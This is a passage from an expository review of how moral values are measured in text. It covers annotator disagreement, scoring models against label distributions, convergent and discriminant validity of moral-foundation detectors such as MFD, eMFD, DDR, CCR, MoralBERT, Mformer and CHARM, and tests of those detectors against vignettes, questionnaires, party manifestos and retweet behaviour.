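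The network already had about 22 labels from each person, so the experiment shows only that group information added little to those labels. In the later *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tried to predict the answers of people the model had never seen. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, and included each rater's age, gender, race and education in the input.

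Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics improved a model's predictions for raters in the training data, but an ID number for each rater improved them much more. Demographics had a negligible effect on predictions for new raters. The gains had come mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model had used the profile to identify individuals. Profiles shared by many raters gave no consistent benefit. All the raters lived in the United States, and a newer model might learn more from the same information. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which demographics predicted ratings better than IDs did, so the result may depend on the data and the model.

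These findings are compatible with real differences between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 52% of another call a post offensive. With enough raters, a researcher could be confident that the difference is real. But the best guess for any individual is "offensive" in both groups, so knowing the person's group doesn't change the prediction. Researchers who want to know how someone reads values are likely to learn more from a few of that person's own labels, which the personalized model of Epstein and colleagues uses.

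### Scoring models against a distribution of labels

If there is no single right label, a model's output can be scored against the whole distribution of human answers. Leonardelli and colleagues organized a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement that did this for irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and sentence inference. For irony, they used the Manhattan distance between the human shares $p_k$ and the predicted shares $q_k$:

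$$d = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

On a contested post from the worked example, 70% of annotators say yes. A model that predicts yes with certainty matches the majority but has a distance of |1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3| = 0.6, while one that predicts a 60% chance of yes has a distance of 0.2. The best entries averaged 0.42 on irony, compared with 0.52 for always predicting the most common distribution.

The competition also scored predictions of individual answers. In the table below, 0 is perfect, but the error measures differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

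| Task | Annotators | Best entry | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Sentence inference | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Predictions were much better in the two tasks with only four annotators, each of whom had labelled every item. But in those tasks, the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations as input. An explanation often reveals the label, so some of the improvement may come from extracting labels from the explanations rather than predicting them.

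The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier answers greatly improved its predictions, while demographics made a negligible difference. Another team, using an older and smaller type of model, improved its predictions by including nationality and ethnicity. The three best teams predicted individuals' answers first and then combined them into a distribution, as Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. Everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these methods work for new people.

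Even a model that predicted the distribution of annotators' labels perfectly wouldn't separate noise from differences in perspective. A 70/30 split among ten annotators could come from two groups that read the post differently, or from ten people who would each say yes 70% of the time. If it comes from two groups, it also depends on recruitment, since five annotators from each group would have split 50/50 on the same post.

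### What the labels can't settle

Whether a model can separate noise from perspective depends on how researchers collect the labels. Suppose group B had only one annotator, who said yes to 30 of the 70 posts that A marked. If that annotator was making random errors, the probability of those exact answers is $(3/7)^{30}(4/7)^{40}$, or about $2^{-69}$. If they were following their own key without error, and that key accepts 3/7 of the posts A accepts, the probability is exactly the same, so no amount of computation can distinguish the two explanations.

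If three B annotators give identical answers, the probability of those answers under random error is about $2^{-207}$, because each annotator would have to make the same mistakes independently. Under a shared key it is still $2^{-69}$, because the key is drawn only once. The evidence for a shared key comes entirely from having the annotators label the same posts. If the researchers had divided the posts so that each had only one B annotator, the two explanations would again fit the answers equally well.

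Repeated labels from a single annotator can separate noise from disagreement, but only if the model allows for personal readings. *BayesPath* (2026) notes that the Dawid–Skene model accepts several labels from the same person for one item. But the model treats them as separate attempts at the one true answer, so it counts two "no" labels from a B annotator as two errors.

Control items, whose answers researchers know in advance, help to detect carelessness. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items as a starting point for a Dawid–Skene model of two language models' labels, and assumed that each language model was right more often than wrong. Some starting point or assumption of this kind is necessary, because swapping every hidden label and reversing every error table would fit the data equally well. For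 value labels, the control items should be ones that every group reads the same way. If the researchers in the worked example took control items from the 40 contested posts and treated A's answers as correct, they would fail B's annotators for disagreeing with A.

Even with complete overlap and repeated labels, the two groups might agree on how strongly each post expresses authority, with B only requiring more before saying yes. A model with one scale and two cut-offs fits the worked example as perfectly as a model with two answer keys. Only the model with two answer keys allows for posts to which B says yes and A says no. The example contains no such posts, so the researchers would have to write some, such as a post that praises obedience without mentioning an order.

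## Whether different detectors of the same value agree with each other

Automatic detectors of moral foundations work in very different ways, but two that measure loyalty should give high scores to the same texts. Such agreement is convergent evidence. Researchers also need discriminant evidence, in this case that a detector's loyalty scores don't simply rise and fall with its care scores.

### Two values, two methods

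Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as regions on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same thing, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. They ask researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. For example, a word list and a trained model could each score the same texts for care and loyalty.

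| | Care, word list | Loyalty, word list | Care, model | Loyalty, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, word list | (0.85) | | | |
| Loyalty, word list | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Care, model | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Loyalty, model | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.35 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The bold figures are the convergent evidence. They are correlations between different methods' measurements of the same value, and should be well above zero. They should also be higher than 0.15 and 0.10, the correlations between different values measured by different methods. Ideally, they are also higher than 0.30 and 0.35, the correlations between different values measured by the same method. If they aren't, a score may depend more on the method than on the value. With three or more values, researchers can also check whether the values relate to each other in the same pattern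 under each method.

High correlations can count against a detector too. If the model's care and loyalty scores correlated at 0.85, about as high as their reliabilities, the two scores would in effect be measuring the same thing. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have given classmates they liked good ratings for everything.

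### How each detector scores a sentence

Suppose a manifesto contains the sentence "We will stand by our soldiers and protect their families." Removing common words such as "we" and "by" leaves "stand", "soldiers", "protect" and "families".

The original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) lists 295 words and word stems, which its creators compiled from thesauruses and their own discussions. Its successor, MFD2, has about 2,100 entries. A text's score for a foundation is the share of its words on that foundation's list. Suppose a four-word sentence contains "protect," "families" and "stand by." If "protect" is listed under care and "families" under loyalty, the sentence scores 1/4 = 0.25 for each. "Stand by" is the clearest sign of loyalty in the sentence, but it doesn't add to the loyalty score because it isn't on the list.

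For the extended dictionary, eMFD, hundreds of crowdworkers highlighted passages in news articles that they associated with a foundation. Each of its more than 3,200 words has a probability for every foundation, based on how often people highlighted the word for that foundation. If the four words have loyalty probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.16, their average is 0.15.

Distributed dictionary representation (DDR) uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. It averages the vectors of the words in a text and compares the result, $\bar{v}$, with the average vector $c$ of a few seed words for the foundation:

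$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{v} \cdot c}{\|\bar{v}\|\,\|c\|}$$

This example uses vectors of two numbers, although real ones often have 300. If the sentence's average is (0.8, 0.6), the care seeds are (1, 0) and the loyalty seeds are (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 0.80 for care and 0.96 for loyalty.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses word vectors differently. It subtracts the average vector of a foundation's vice words from that of its virtue words to get an axis from vice to virtue. It then measures how far the words in a language model's justification lie from a baseline on that axis. Because it squares the distances, praise for loyalty and condemnation of betrayal can both raise the score.

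Contextualized construct representation (CCR) uses a language model to turn whole sentences into vectors, then compares them with statements from a psychological questionnaire. The manifesto sentence would probably score high for loyalty if the questionnaire included a statement that people should stick by their relatives. CCR's results therefore depend on the wording of the questionnaire as much as DDR's depend on the seed words.

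MoralBERT consists of ten language models, each trained on human labels to estimate the probability that a text expresses one virtue or vice. The models could learn from examples that "stand by" signals loyalty, but they also inherit the labels' weaknesses. The Reddit corpus doesn't distinguish virtues from vices, so *MoralBERT* used automatic sentiment scores to separate them. A sad comment about nursing a dying parent could therefore count as harm in the training data, even though it describes care.

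The table below gives invented scores for the sentence under each method.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Care | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD or MFD2 | Share of words on the list | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| eMFD | Average word probability | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| DDR | Similarity to seed words | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| CCR | Similarity to questionnaire statements | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| MoralBERT | Probability from a trained model | 0.70 | 0.85 |

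These numbers are on different scales, so we can't compare 0.96 from DDR with 0.15 from the eMFD. We can still check whether the detectors rank a set of texts in the same order.

### Six detectors on 810 party manifestos

Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, compared all six detectors on 810 manifestos in English, German, Dutch or Spanish from 324 parties in 29 countries. They first used English versions of all the manifestos, scoring each of the 961,455 sentences and averaging the scores for each manifesto. Hopp led the development of the eMFD, but the results don't favour it much.

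Agreement between detectors was measured with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on whether two detectors put the same manifesto higher in each pair. If there are no ties, a tau of 0 means the detectors agree on half of the pairs, as expected by chance, and a tau of 0.6 means they agree on 80%.

Averaged over the foundations, the correlations between most detectors were close to zero. The clearest exception was the MFD and MFD2, but they share much of their vocabulary, so their agreement provides little independent evidence for either. CCR correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD. The eMFD was uncorrelated with the other two word lists, although all three work by looking up words. An average near zero could combine positive correlations for some foundations with negative ones for others, but even then the detectors could hardly be used interchangeably.

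The detectors also differed in how well they separated the foundations.

| Detector | Mean score | Standard deviation divided by mean | Correlations between its scores for different foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD | 0.05 | 0.93 | Almost none |
| MFD2 | 0.06 | 0.89 | Almost none |
| eMFD | 0.05 | 0.19 | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5 |
| DDR | 0.43 | 0.07 | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
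| MoralBERT | 0.04 | 1.19 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

DDR barely distinguishes one foundation from another, probably because the seed words for different foundations are similar. In the two-number example, the care and loyalty seeds have a similarity of 0.6. With seeds this similar, a manifesto written in generally moral or political language will score highly on every foundation. DDR might do better with different word vectors. Stecker and Hopp used vectors trained on Wikipedia, and they note that an earlier study got better results with vectors trained on news.

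They suggest that DDR could still suit researchers who want to collect possibly moral texts for people to annotate, because it picks up a higher "moral signal". This seems doubtful. DDR's mean of 0.43 is a similarity, while the MFD's 0.05 is a share of words, so the higher number doesn't mean that DDR detected more moral content, and a text with little moral content might also score 0.4 on DDR.

Low correlations between a detector's scores for different moral foundations don't prove that the detector works. The Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) produces scores that are almost uncorrelated, but so would a detector that scored each foundation independently at random.

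### When the choice of detector reverses a finding

To see whether these differences affect conclusions, Stecker and Hopp repeated an earlier study of ideology and moral language. They used 92 manifestos for which they had expert ratings of each party on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. For each detector and foundation, they tested whether the rating predicted the manifesto's score, controlling for the year and whether the party was in government.

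More traditionalist parties used less fairness language when measured with the word lists, but more when measured with CCR. The eMFD and DDR mostly showed no relationship between ideology and moral language. Depending on the detector, a researcher could therefore report support for Moral Foundations Theory, evidence against it or no clear result either way. The MFD results were also odd on their own, because the effects for fairness and cheating went in the same direction, as did those for loyalty and betrayal.

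The study involved dozens of tests, so some of the effects are probably due to chance. It also differed from the original study, which analysed sentences instead of whole manifestos and controlled for sentiment. It is therefore weak evidence about what the original study should have found, but better evidence that the choice of detector affects the results, because every detector scored the same manifestos.

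Stecker and Hopp also scored each manifesto in its original language with a translated version of each detector, and compared the result with the English score. For CCR, the correlations were mostly around 0.6. For the MFD, they ranged from 0 to above 0.5, and the German version did especially badly on authority and sanctity. The paper is inconsistent about DDR. The results section gives correlations mostly above 0.6, but the discussion describes them as the lowest overall. Even if the higher figures are right, DDR could be measuring the same general quality in both languages without measuring any particular foundation.

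*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) later used a translated eMFD to score language models' moral reasoning in several languages. The team translated each term back into English to check that it had kept its meaning. This can catch a bad translation, but it doesn't show whether CCR or MoralBERT would find the same differences between languages. Comparing languages also requires conditions that a correlation can't establish.

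### Dictionaries against human readers

Comparing detectors with each other can't show which is closest to a human reading. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) compared four dictionaries with human annotations of German manifestos from the 2021 election. The 18 texts covered what each of six parties wrote on migration, culture and the media. Two coders highlighted passages that presented something as moral or immoral. Four coders then assigned moral foundations to the passages, and the team kept the labels that at least three of them chose.

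No dictionary's scores correlated significantly with the human scores for all four foundations the coders found. The best was the English version of a dictionary designed for political texts, whose scores correlated significantly for care, fairness and loyalty but not authority. Its German version did worse, even though the team applied it to the original text and applied the English version to a machine translation.

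With only 18 texts, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would fail to find a significant correlation more than 40% of the time. Rehbein and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that dictionaries are not a valid way to study morality in text.

The human benchmark may also look more consistent than it was. The scores based on the two coders' highlights correlated at 0.79 to 0.98, but both sets of scores apparently used the same foundation labels from the group of four. If so, the correlation shows only that the two coders highlighted similar amounts of each kind of passage. The four coders' agreement on the foundations was lower, with an alpha of 0.56.

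The errors the team found by reading the texts are more convincing than the correlations. The MFD gave the Greens a high authority score partly because it counted the word "legal" in sentences such as "Non-profit journalism needs legal certainty". The word "fighting" in "fighting the causes of flight" counted towards harm, although the coders labelled the phrase as care. The coders found no purity, but some texts on culture scored for it because of words such as "sickness", which referred to sick pay for artists. The dictionaries also missed "preserving Germany's cultural identity", which the coders labelled as loyalty. Only about 20% of the highlighted passages named an abstract value such as freedom. Most described actions or goals, often without obviously moral words.

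Even a correctly identified word may not express the author's view. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative politician who said in parliament that the Greens were calling for "fair digital markets". A dictionary counts "fair" as the politician's own appeal to fairness.

The scoring formula also affects whether detectors agree. Suppose two 1,000-word texts each contain ten care words, but one has ten words for other foundations and the other has 30. If we divide by the length of the text, both score 1% for care. If we divide by the number of moral words, the first scores 50% and the other 25%. Rehbein and colleagues tried both methods and found hardly any significant correlations between detectors when they divided by the number of moral words, even between dictionaries.

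### Two defences of the detectors

The makers of these detectors could reply that they didn't build them for manifestos. The MFD was first tested on sermons, the eMFD was built from news articles, and MoralBERT was trained on social media. Good evidence supports this reply. The MFD's own developers reported that it failed to find distinctive moral content in speeches at American party conventions. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) notes that MoralBERT tends to do worse even on a social media dataset it wasn't trained on. In the German study, the dictionary designed for politics did best.

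If this is the explanation, the detectors could still be valid on the kinds of text they were built for, but that doesn't help researchers who use them on manifestos. Husson (2024), in *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary*, applied new translations of the MFD to manifestos from 31 elections in nine European countries. It is also unclear which method transfers best. Stecker and Hopp favour CCR for multilingual work, while *Neural text embeddings in psychological research* argues that simple word vectors, such as those in DDR, may generalize better across genres.

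Another defence is that averaging over a manifesto can hide agreement about its sentences, and this is possible. Suppose two detectors read two manifestos of 100 sentences each and correctly find the same 20 sentences about care in each manifesto. The first detector also wrongly marks five sentences in manifesto A, and the second wrongly marks five in manifesto B. They agree on 190 of the 200 sentences, with a kappa of 0.86, but the first detector scores A above B, 25 to 20, and the second scores B above A by the same margin.

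Agreement on individual sentences would help someone who wants to find sentences about care, but not someone who wants to compare parties. Averaging sentence scores usually strengthens agreement because random errors cancel out, and these manifestos have nearly 1,200 sentences on average. If the detectors agree on sentences, their remaining errors must vary systematically from one manifesto to another. Stecker and Hopp scored every sentence, so correlating those scores would show whether the detectors agree at that level.

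Low reliability can also weaken a correlation. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend removing measurement error with a statistical model before applying Campbell and Fiske's criteria. But correlations this low would stay low after the correction. If two detectors each had a reliability of 0.5 and correlated at 0.05, the corrected correlation would be only 0.10.

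### What a lack of agreement proves

Two detectors that both measure loyalty well can't be unrelated. If they correlate with the true amount of loyalty in the texts at $r_1$ and $r_2$, their correlation with each other must satisfy

$$r_{12} \geq r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If two detectors each correlate with loyalty at 0.8, they must correlate with each other at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 or more. If they don't correlate with each other at all, their correlations with loyalty can't both exceed about 0.71. For four detectors that are all uncorrelated with one another, the limit is 0.5. These limits apply to ordinary correlations, so they are only a rough guide to results reported as Kendall's tau. Still, correlations near zero mean that the six detectors can't all be good measures of the same foundations in these manifestos.

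The formula doesn't identify which detectors are bad. One detector could be perfect and the others useless, or they could all be poor. Taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because the MFD and MFD2 would usually give the same result. Stecker and Hopp report that CCR came closest to the human coding of "traditional morality" in the manifestos, which is a point in its favour, but that category covers only part of what the five foundations are meant to cover.

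Campbell and Fiske also suggest that the trait may not be a single thing. A word list measures how often a party uses the vocabulary of loyalty, CCR measures how closely its sentences resemble those in a questionnaire, and MoralBERT estimates whether annotators would see loyalty in them. The German coders labelled a demand for "permanent and effective protection of the EU's external borders" as loyalty, while the dictionaries gave it no loyalty score. This is an error only if the researcher wants to know whether the party appeals to loyalty, rather than how often it uses words from the list.

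## Testing detectors against evidence from outside the labels

Comparing detectors that disagree can't show which one is right. Developers usually check a classifier on a held-out test set, which is made up of labelled texts they kept out of training. But the same annotators labelled the training texts and the test set, so a classifier that had only learned their habits would do well on the test set too. To find out whether loyalty labels identify loyalty, researchers need an independent criterion, something outside the labels that a good loyalty detector should predict.

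### How AUC works

Many of these tests report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen text with the label higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two posts that express loyalty, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three posts that don't. Pairing each loyalty post with each of the others makes six pairs. The loyalty post scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

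AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common the label is. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it also means that a detector with a high AUC can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. One with an AUC of about 0.88 might find 80% of the posts about purity and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. If 20 of 1,000 posts are about purity, it would flag 16 of them and 196 others, so only about one flagged post in 13 would be about purity.

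### Texts written to violate one foundation

The most direct test uses texts written to involve a particular value. In 2015, Scott Clifford and colleagues published a set of short vignettes, each describing someone violating one moral foundation. In a fairness vignette, a politician spends federal tax money on an extension to his house.

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* reports results on these vignettes and on several sets of human labels. Mformer has five classifiers, one for each foundation, trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences.

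| Texts | Source of the right answer | Mformer's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets, comments and news sentences | The annotators of the training data | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| 115 vignettes | The psychologists who wrote them | 0.95 for authority, 0.75 for loyalty |
| 320 debate arguments | Other annotators | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| About 29,000 everyday moral rules (Social Chemistry) | Other annotators | 0.70 to 0.80 |
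| About 11,000 rules behind chatbot answers (Moral Integrity Corpus) | Other annotators | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Mformer's held-out scores for authority and loyalty were almost the same, so they did not reveal the gap that appeared on the vignettes. Its developers found that it tended to mistake loyalty for authority, as in a vignette about a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team. The word "head" may have caused that error, and the developers could check this by deleting the word.

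However, only 16 of the 115 vignettes concern loyalty, going by the percentages in Fu and Rizoiu (2026), *Less Is Moral*. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.89 for the loyalty AUC. The gap between loyalty and authority is probably real, but we can't conclude anything from the 0.76 that a simpler classifier scored on loyalty.

The last three rows of the table are less independent tests because they compare Mformer's output with other human labels. They can show that Mformer hasn't merely learned the habits of one group of annotators, but not that annotators in general recognize the foundations. The Mformer team attributes the lower scores to noise in the labels. In one of its examples, Mformer gave a high care score to a rule that people should temper honesty with compassion, which annotators hadn't labelled as care. Mformer's score seems right in that case.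 But if developers blame the labels for every disagreement, no result can count against the detector. To find out which is wrong, they would need to have people relabel a random sample of the disagreements without seeing either answer.

Newer detectors do better on the vignettes. Fu and Rizoiu list average AUCs of 0.81 for Mformer, 0.89 for their own detector, CHARM, and 0.96 for MoVa, which prompts a language model. Small differences in such lists mean little. For example, they list Mformer's average on Social Chemistry as 0.70, but Mformer's own paper reports 0.70 as its lowest score on any foundation.

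Each vignette describes one wrong act in one plain sentence, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector can handle praise, irony or two values at once.

### The author's own questionnaire

Detectors can also be tested against what writers report about themselves. In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) paired 107,798 Facebook status updates with their 2,691 writers' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much each moral foundation matters to a person. They found that people's language carried information about their moral concerns, but that the strength of the relationship varied between foundations.

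In an earlier study, *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020) used a dictionary of moral words to analyze the language of 2,688 Facebook users. People who used more virtue words reported more concern for care and purity, while those who used more vice words reported less concern for authority. If the two kinds of language relate to an author's concerns in opposite directions, a detector that merges virtue and vice into one score, as Mformer does, could hide both relationships.

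Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) made a similar comparison for Schwartz values in *Values in Words*. They asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and to complete the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate how important each of 57 items is to them. The researchers identified 16 themes in the essays by looking for words that tended to appear together. They then calculated the percentage of each person's words that belonged to each theme, so someone with four "empathy" words in a 100-word essay scored 4% for empathy.

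The themes correlated with the survey scores in sensible ways. Honesty words correlated with benevolence and indulgence words with stimulation, but the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2. Boyd and colleagues describe the results as considerably weaker than they would expect if the essays and the survey measured the same thing, and conclude that questionnaires give an inadequate picture of people's values.

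Their main illustration doesn't fully support this. In it, one participant wrote about treating people morally, earning money honestly and staying positive. Boyd and colleagues say this person's survey scores showed no particularly strong values. But the score for power was −1.72, far below the person's average across all items, which suggests the person cares very little about status or control. People who describe what matters to them rarely list what doesn't, so an essay can miss information that a questionnaire captures.

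A low correlation could mean that the detector is bad, or that people don't write much about the values they hold. Someone can care deeply about loyalty and post mostly about recipes. If the detector's errors are unrelated to what authors hold, then

$$r_{\text{detector, held}} = r_{\text{detector, expressed}} \times r_{\text{expressed, held}}$$

If a loyalty detector correlates with authors' questionnaire scores at 0.15, that correlation alone can't show how good the detector is. It might be a poor detector (0.3) of something that reflects authors' values fairly well (0.5), or a better detector (0.5) of something that reflects them poorly (0.3).

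To find out why a detector's loyalty scores correlate at only 0.15 with authors' questionnaire scores, researchers could have many people read the same posts and rate how much loyalty each author expresses. If the readers' average rating also correlates with the questionnaire at only 0.15, the cause is probably the weak link between expressing a value and holding it. If the readers' average correlates at 0.40, the detector is missing something that readers notice. A low correlation is therefore strong evidence against using a detector to profile authors, but weak evidence against one that claims only to label what posts express.

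A high correlation can mislead too. Suppose religious people tend to score highly on purity and often mention church. A model could then predict their purity scores from posts about choir practice, although those posts don't express purity.

### Whether the labels form a circle

Schwartz's theory makes a prediction that doesn't require any information about authors. Labels that measure his values should reproduce the circle.

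Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, tested this on 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. They used labels from human experts, so the result concerns the labels and not a classifier trained on them. For each pair of values, they compared how often the two occurred in the same sentence with how often they would do so by chance. In its simplest form, the ratio is

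$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)}$$

If 2% of all sentences express tradition but 4.8% of those about hedonism do, the ratio is 2.4. The theory predicts high ratios for neighbouring values and low ones for opposites.

Several pairs fitted the theory. Hedonism often occurred with stimulation, and tradition with benevolence, while conformity rarely occurred with stimulation. But hedonism and tradition, which are almost opposite on the circle, had a ratio of 2.41. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute this to sentences about traditional festivities and national celebrations. Power and hedonism had a ratio of only 0.21, although only achievement lies between them.

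The labels on the festival sentences may still be correct. Schwartz's circle describes which values people find hard to pursue together, but a sentence can mention two conflicting values because the writer wants to discuss the conflict. The experts also marked whether each value was attained or constrained, so researchers could test the prediction separately on sentences that present both values as attained and on sentences that present one as a threat to the other.

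The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The experts who settled disagreements assigned several values to a sentence only when the distinction between them was unclear. Neighbouring values are the easiest to confuse, so some of the high ratios may reflect uncertainty about which value applied. The same problem would arise with a classifier. In the Russian-language study, half of the language models' errors fell on a neighbouring value, so the errors also partly followed the circle. Reproducing the circle is good evidence that labels aren't random, but a detector also needs to pass a test of telling neighbouring values apart.

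In Boyd and colleagues' essays, too, each theme's correlations with the ten survey values tended to rise and fall in a wave, as the theory predicts. For example, religious words correlated positively with tradition and negatively with self-direction, which is on the other side of the circle. The essay themes did better on the shape of the correlations than on their size.

### Sharing, verdicts and party

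Behaviour is an appealing test because it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Fu and Rizoiu applied CHARM, a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter language model, to tweets about COVID-19 from March and April 2020. They averaged the moral scores of each user's most strongly moral tweets into a profile, then trained another model to predict which users had retweeted which authors more than five times.

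| Information the model could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.92 |
| Everything except moral scores | 0.90 |
| Everything except past interactions | 0.85 |
| The author's moral scores only | 0.84 |
| The retweeter's moral scores only | 0.72 |

Moral scores alone predicted retweets quite well (0.84), but they added only 0.02 to what the other information could already predict. The 0.84 could also have little to do with morality. A profile of several numbers can identify an individual author, so if the same authors appeared in the training and test data, the model could have learned which accounts attract retweets. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic profiles helped a model in much this way. Fu and Rizoiu could rule this out by testing only on authors absent from the training data.

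They also found that users tended to retweet authors with similar moral profiles. The correlation across retweet links was highest for loyalty (0.46) and lowest for purity (0.27). But people who retweet each other often write about the same topics, so any score that depends on topic would show a similar pattern. To show that CHARM detects loyalty, they would need to find that its loyalty scores predict retweets among people discussing the same topic.

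They also checked CHARM more directly, against three people's labels for 100 of the tweets. The AUC was 0.84, but the average precision, which falls when a detector ranks texts without a label above texts with it, was only 0.56. The authors rightly advise caution about the rarer foundations.

Boyd and colleagues also asked participants to write a second essay about everything they had done in the past week, and report that language predicted behaviour better than the value survey did. However, the language measure of values and the measure of behaviour both came from participants' own writing and shared some vocabulary. "Church" belongs to a value theme (faith) and a behaviour theme (meetings), and "friend" also appears in both kinds of theme. Someone who likes to write about church will score highly on both measures, so the comparison is unfair to the survey.

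The Mformer team related its scores to moral verdicts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One man planned to invite his atheist friends to his wedding party but not to the Catholic ceremony. Compared with comments that didn't take his side, those that did had 1.57 times the odds of involving care and 0.40 times the odds of involving fairness. The team's explanation is that he was being considerate but should have treated all his guests alike. That is plausible, but a prediction made in advance would have been better evidence, because the team could have explained the opposite result for care just as easily by saying that leaving friends out is unkind.

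Researchers who compare known groups start with a prediction of how they will differ. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that conservatives will put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity. Sterling and Jost's *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse* (2018) analyzed 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 US residents and found more language about these three foundations among conservatives and more about fairness among liberals. The Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* describes a similar result for the eMFD, which detected more emphasis on loyalty and authority in Breitbart, a far-right news site, and more on care and fairness in The Huffington Post. The eMFD was also better than earlier dictionaries at predicting how often people shared articles on Facebook.

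A detector can pass such tests just by picking up what each group writes about. The eMFD's authority words include "immigrant" and "separatist", so a site that reports more on immigration could score higher on authority whatever its moral views. Similarly, the MFD2 lists "mother" under care and "father" under authority, so Reddit posts that mention mothers score higher on care. The Mformer team found no significant difference of this kind in its own detector's scores.

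The party results in Scharfbillig and colleagues' data are mostly as expected, with conservative parties scoring highest on tradition and green parties emphasizing nature. But nationalist and radical right-wing parties scored highest on caring and humility as well as on power, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between helping others and seeking status. The annotators may also have recognized some of the parties and labelled what they expected to find. Hiding party names would reduce this risk but not remove it.

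### New topics

A detector that measures loyalty should still do so when the topic changes. In 2022, Liscio and colleagues studied how well moral classifiers transfer between topics. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (2023), Liscio, Araque and colleagues looked for the reasons behind those results. They trained a classifier for each of the seven topics in the Twitter corpus and estimated how much each word pushed that classifier towards each label, in standard deviations above the average word.

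Some words had similar effects across topics. "Equality" strongly suggested fairness in tweets about both All Lives Matter (21.9) and Black Lives Matter (27.7). But "treason" had a much weaker influence on betrayal in the All Lives Matter tweets (2.6) than in the Black Lives Matter tweets (24.6). "Brotherhood" was a strong sign of purity in the All Lives Matter tweets (26.9), although it would normally suggest loyalty. Only 81 of those tweets carried the purity label, so the classifier could have learned this association from a few repeated slogans.

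Liscio and colleagues combined these differences into a distance between topics. The greater the distance, the worse a classifier for one topic did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.79). This could help researchers predict when a detector will fail, but the experiment was not a clean test of new topics because, as the paper describes the training, each classifier trained on the other six topics before its own. The hurricane classifier, for example, had an F1 of 88.0 on Black Lives Matter tweets, but it had already trained on that topic. The scores may therefore reflect what the classifiers retained from earlier training, and would probably be lower on a topic they had never seen.

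Fu and Rizoiu did leave whole collections of text out of CHARM's training.

| Texts | AUC with full training | AUC when training left these texts out |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| News sentences | 0.83 | 0.52 |

CHARM did poorly at detecting moral foundations in kinds of text that it hadn't trained on, but training may have gone badly in some of the runs. Without the Reddit comments, its AUC on the vignettes also fell, from 0.89 to 0.53. MoralBERT, which trained on tweets alone, scored 0.80 on the same vignettes, so a lack of Reddit comments can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the runs with different random starting points would show how much of the drop comes from the missing texts.

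Word lists can also fail on new topics. Ponizovskiy and colleagues published a dictionary of Schwartz values in 2020, and Scharfbillig and colleagues object that dictionaries of this kind can't handle ambiguous words such as "party". The word may suggest hedonism in a diary, but in a manifesto it usually means a political organization.

### A detector that passes one test and fails another

The eMFD's scores differed as expected between Breitbart and The Huffington Post, but Stecker and Hopp mostly found no relationship between its scores and party ideology in manifestos. The eMFD may work better on news than on manifestos, or the differences between the two sites' scores may reflect what they cover.

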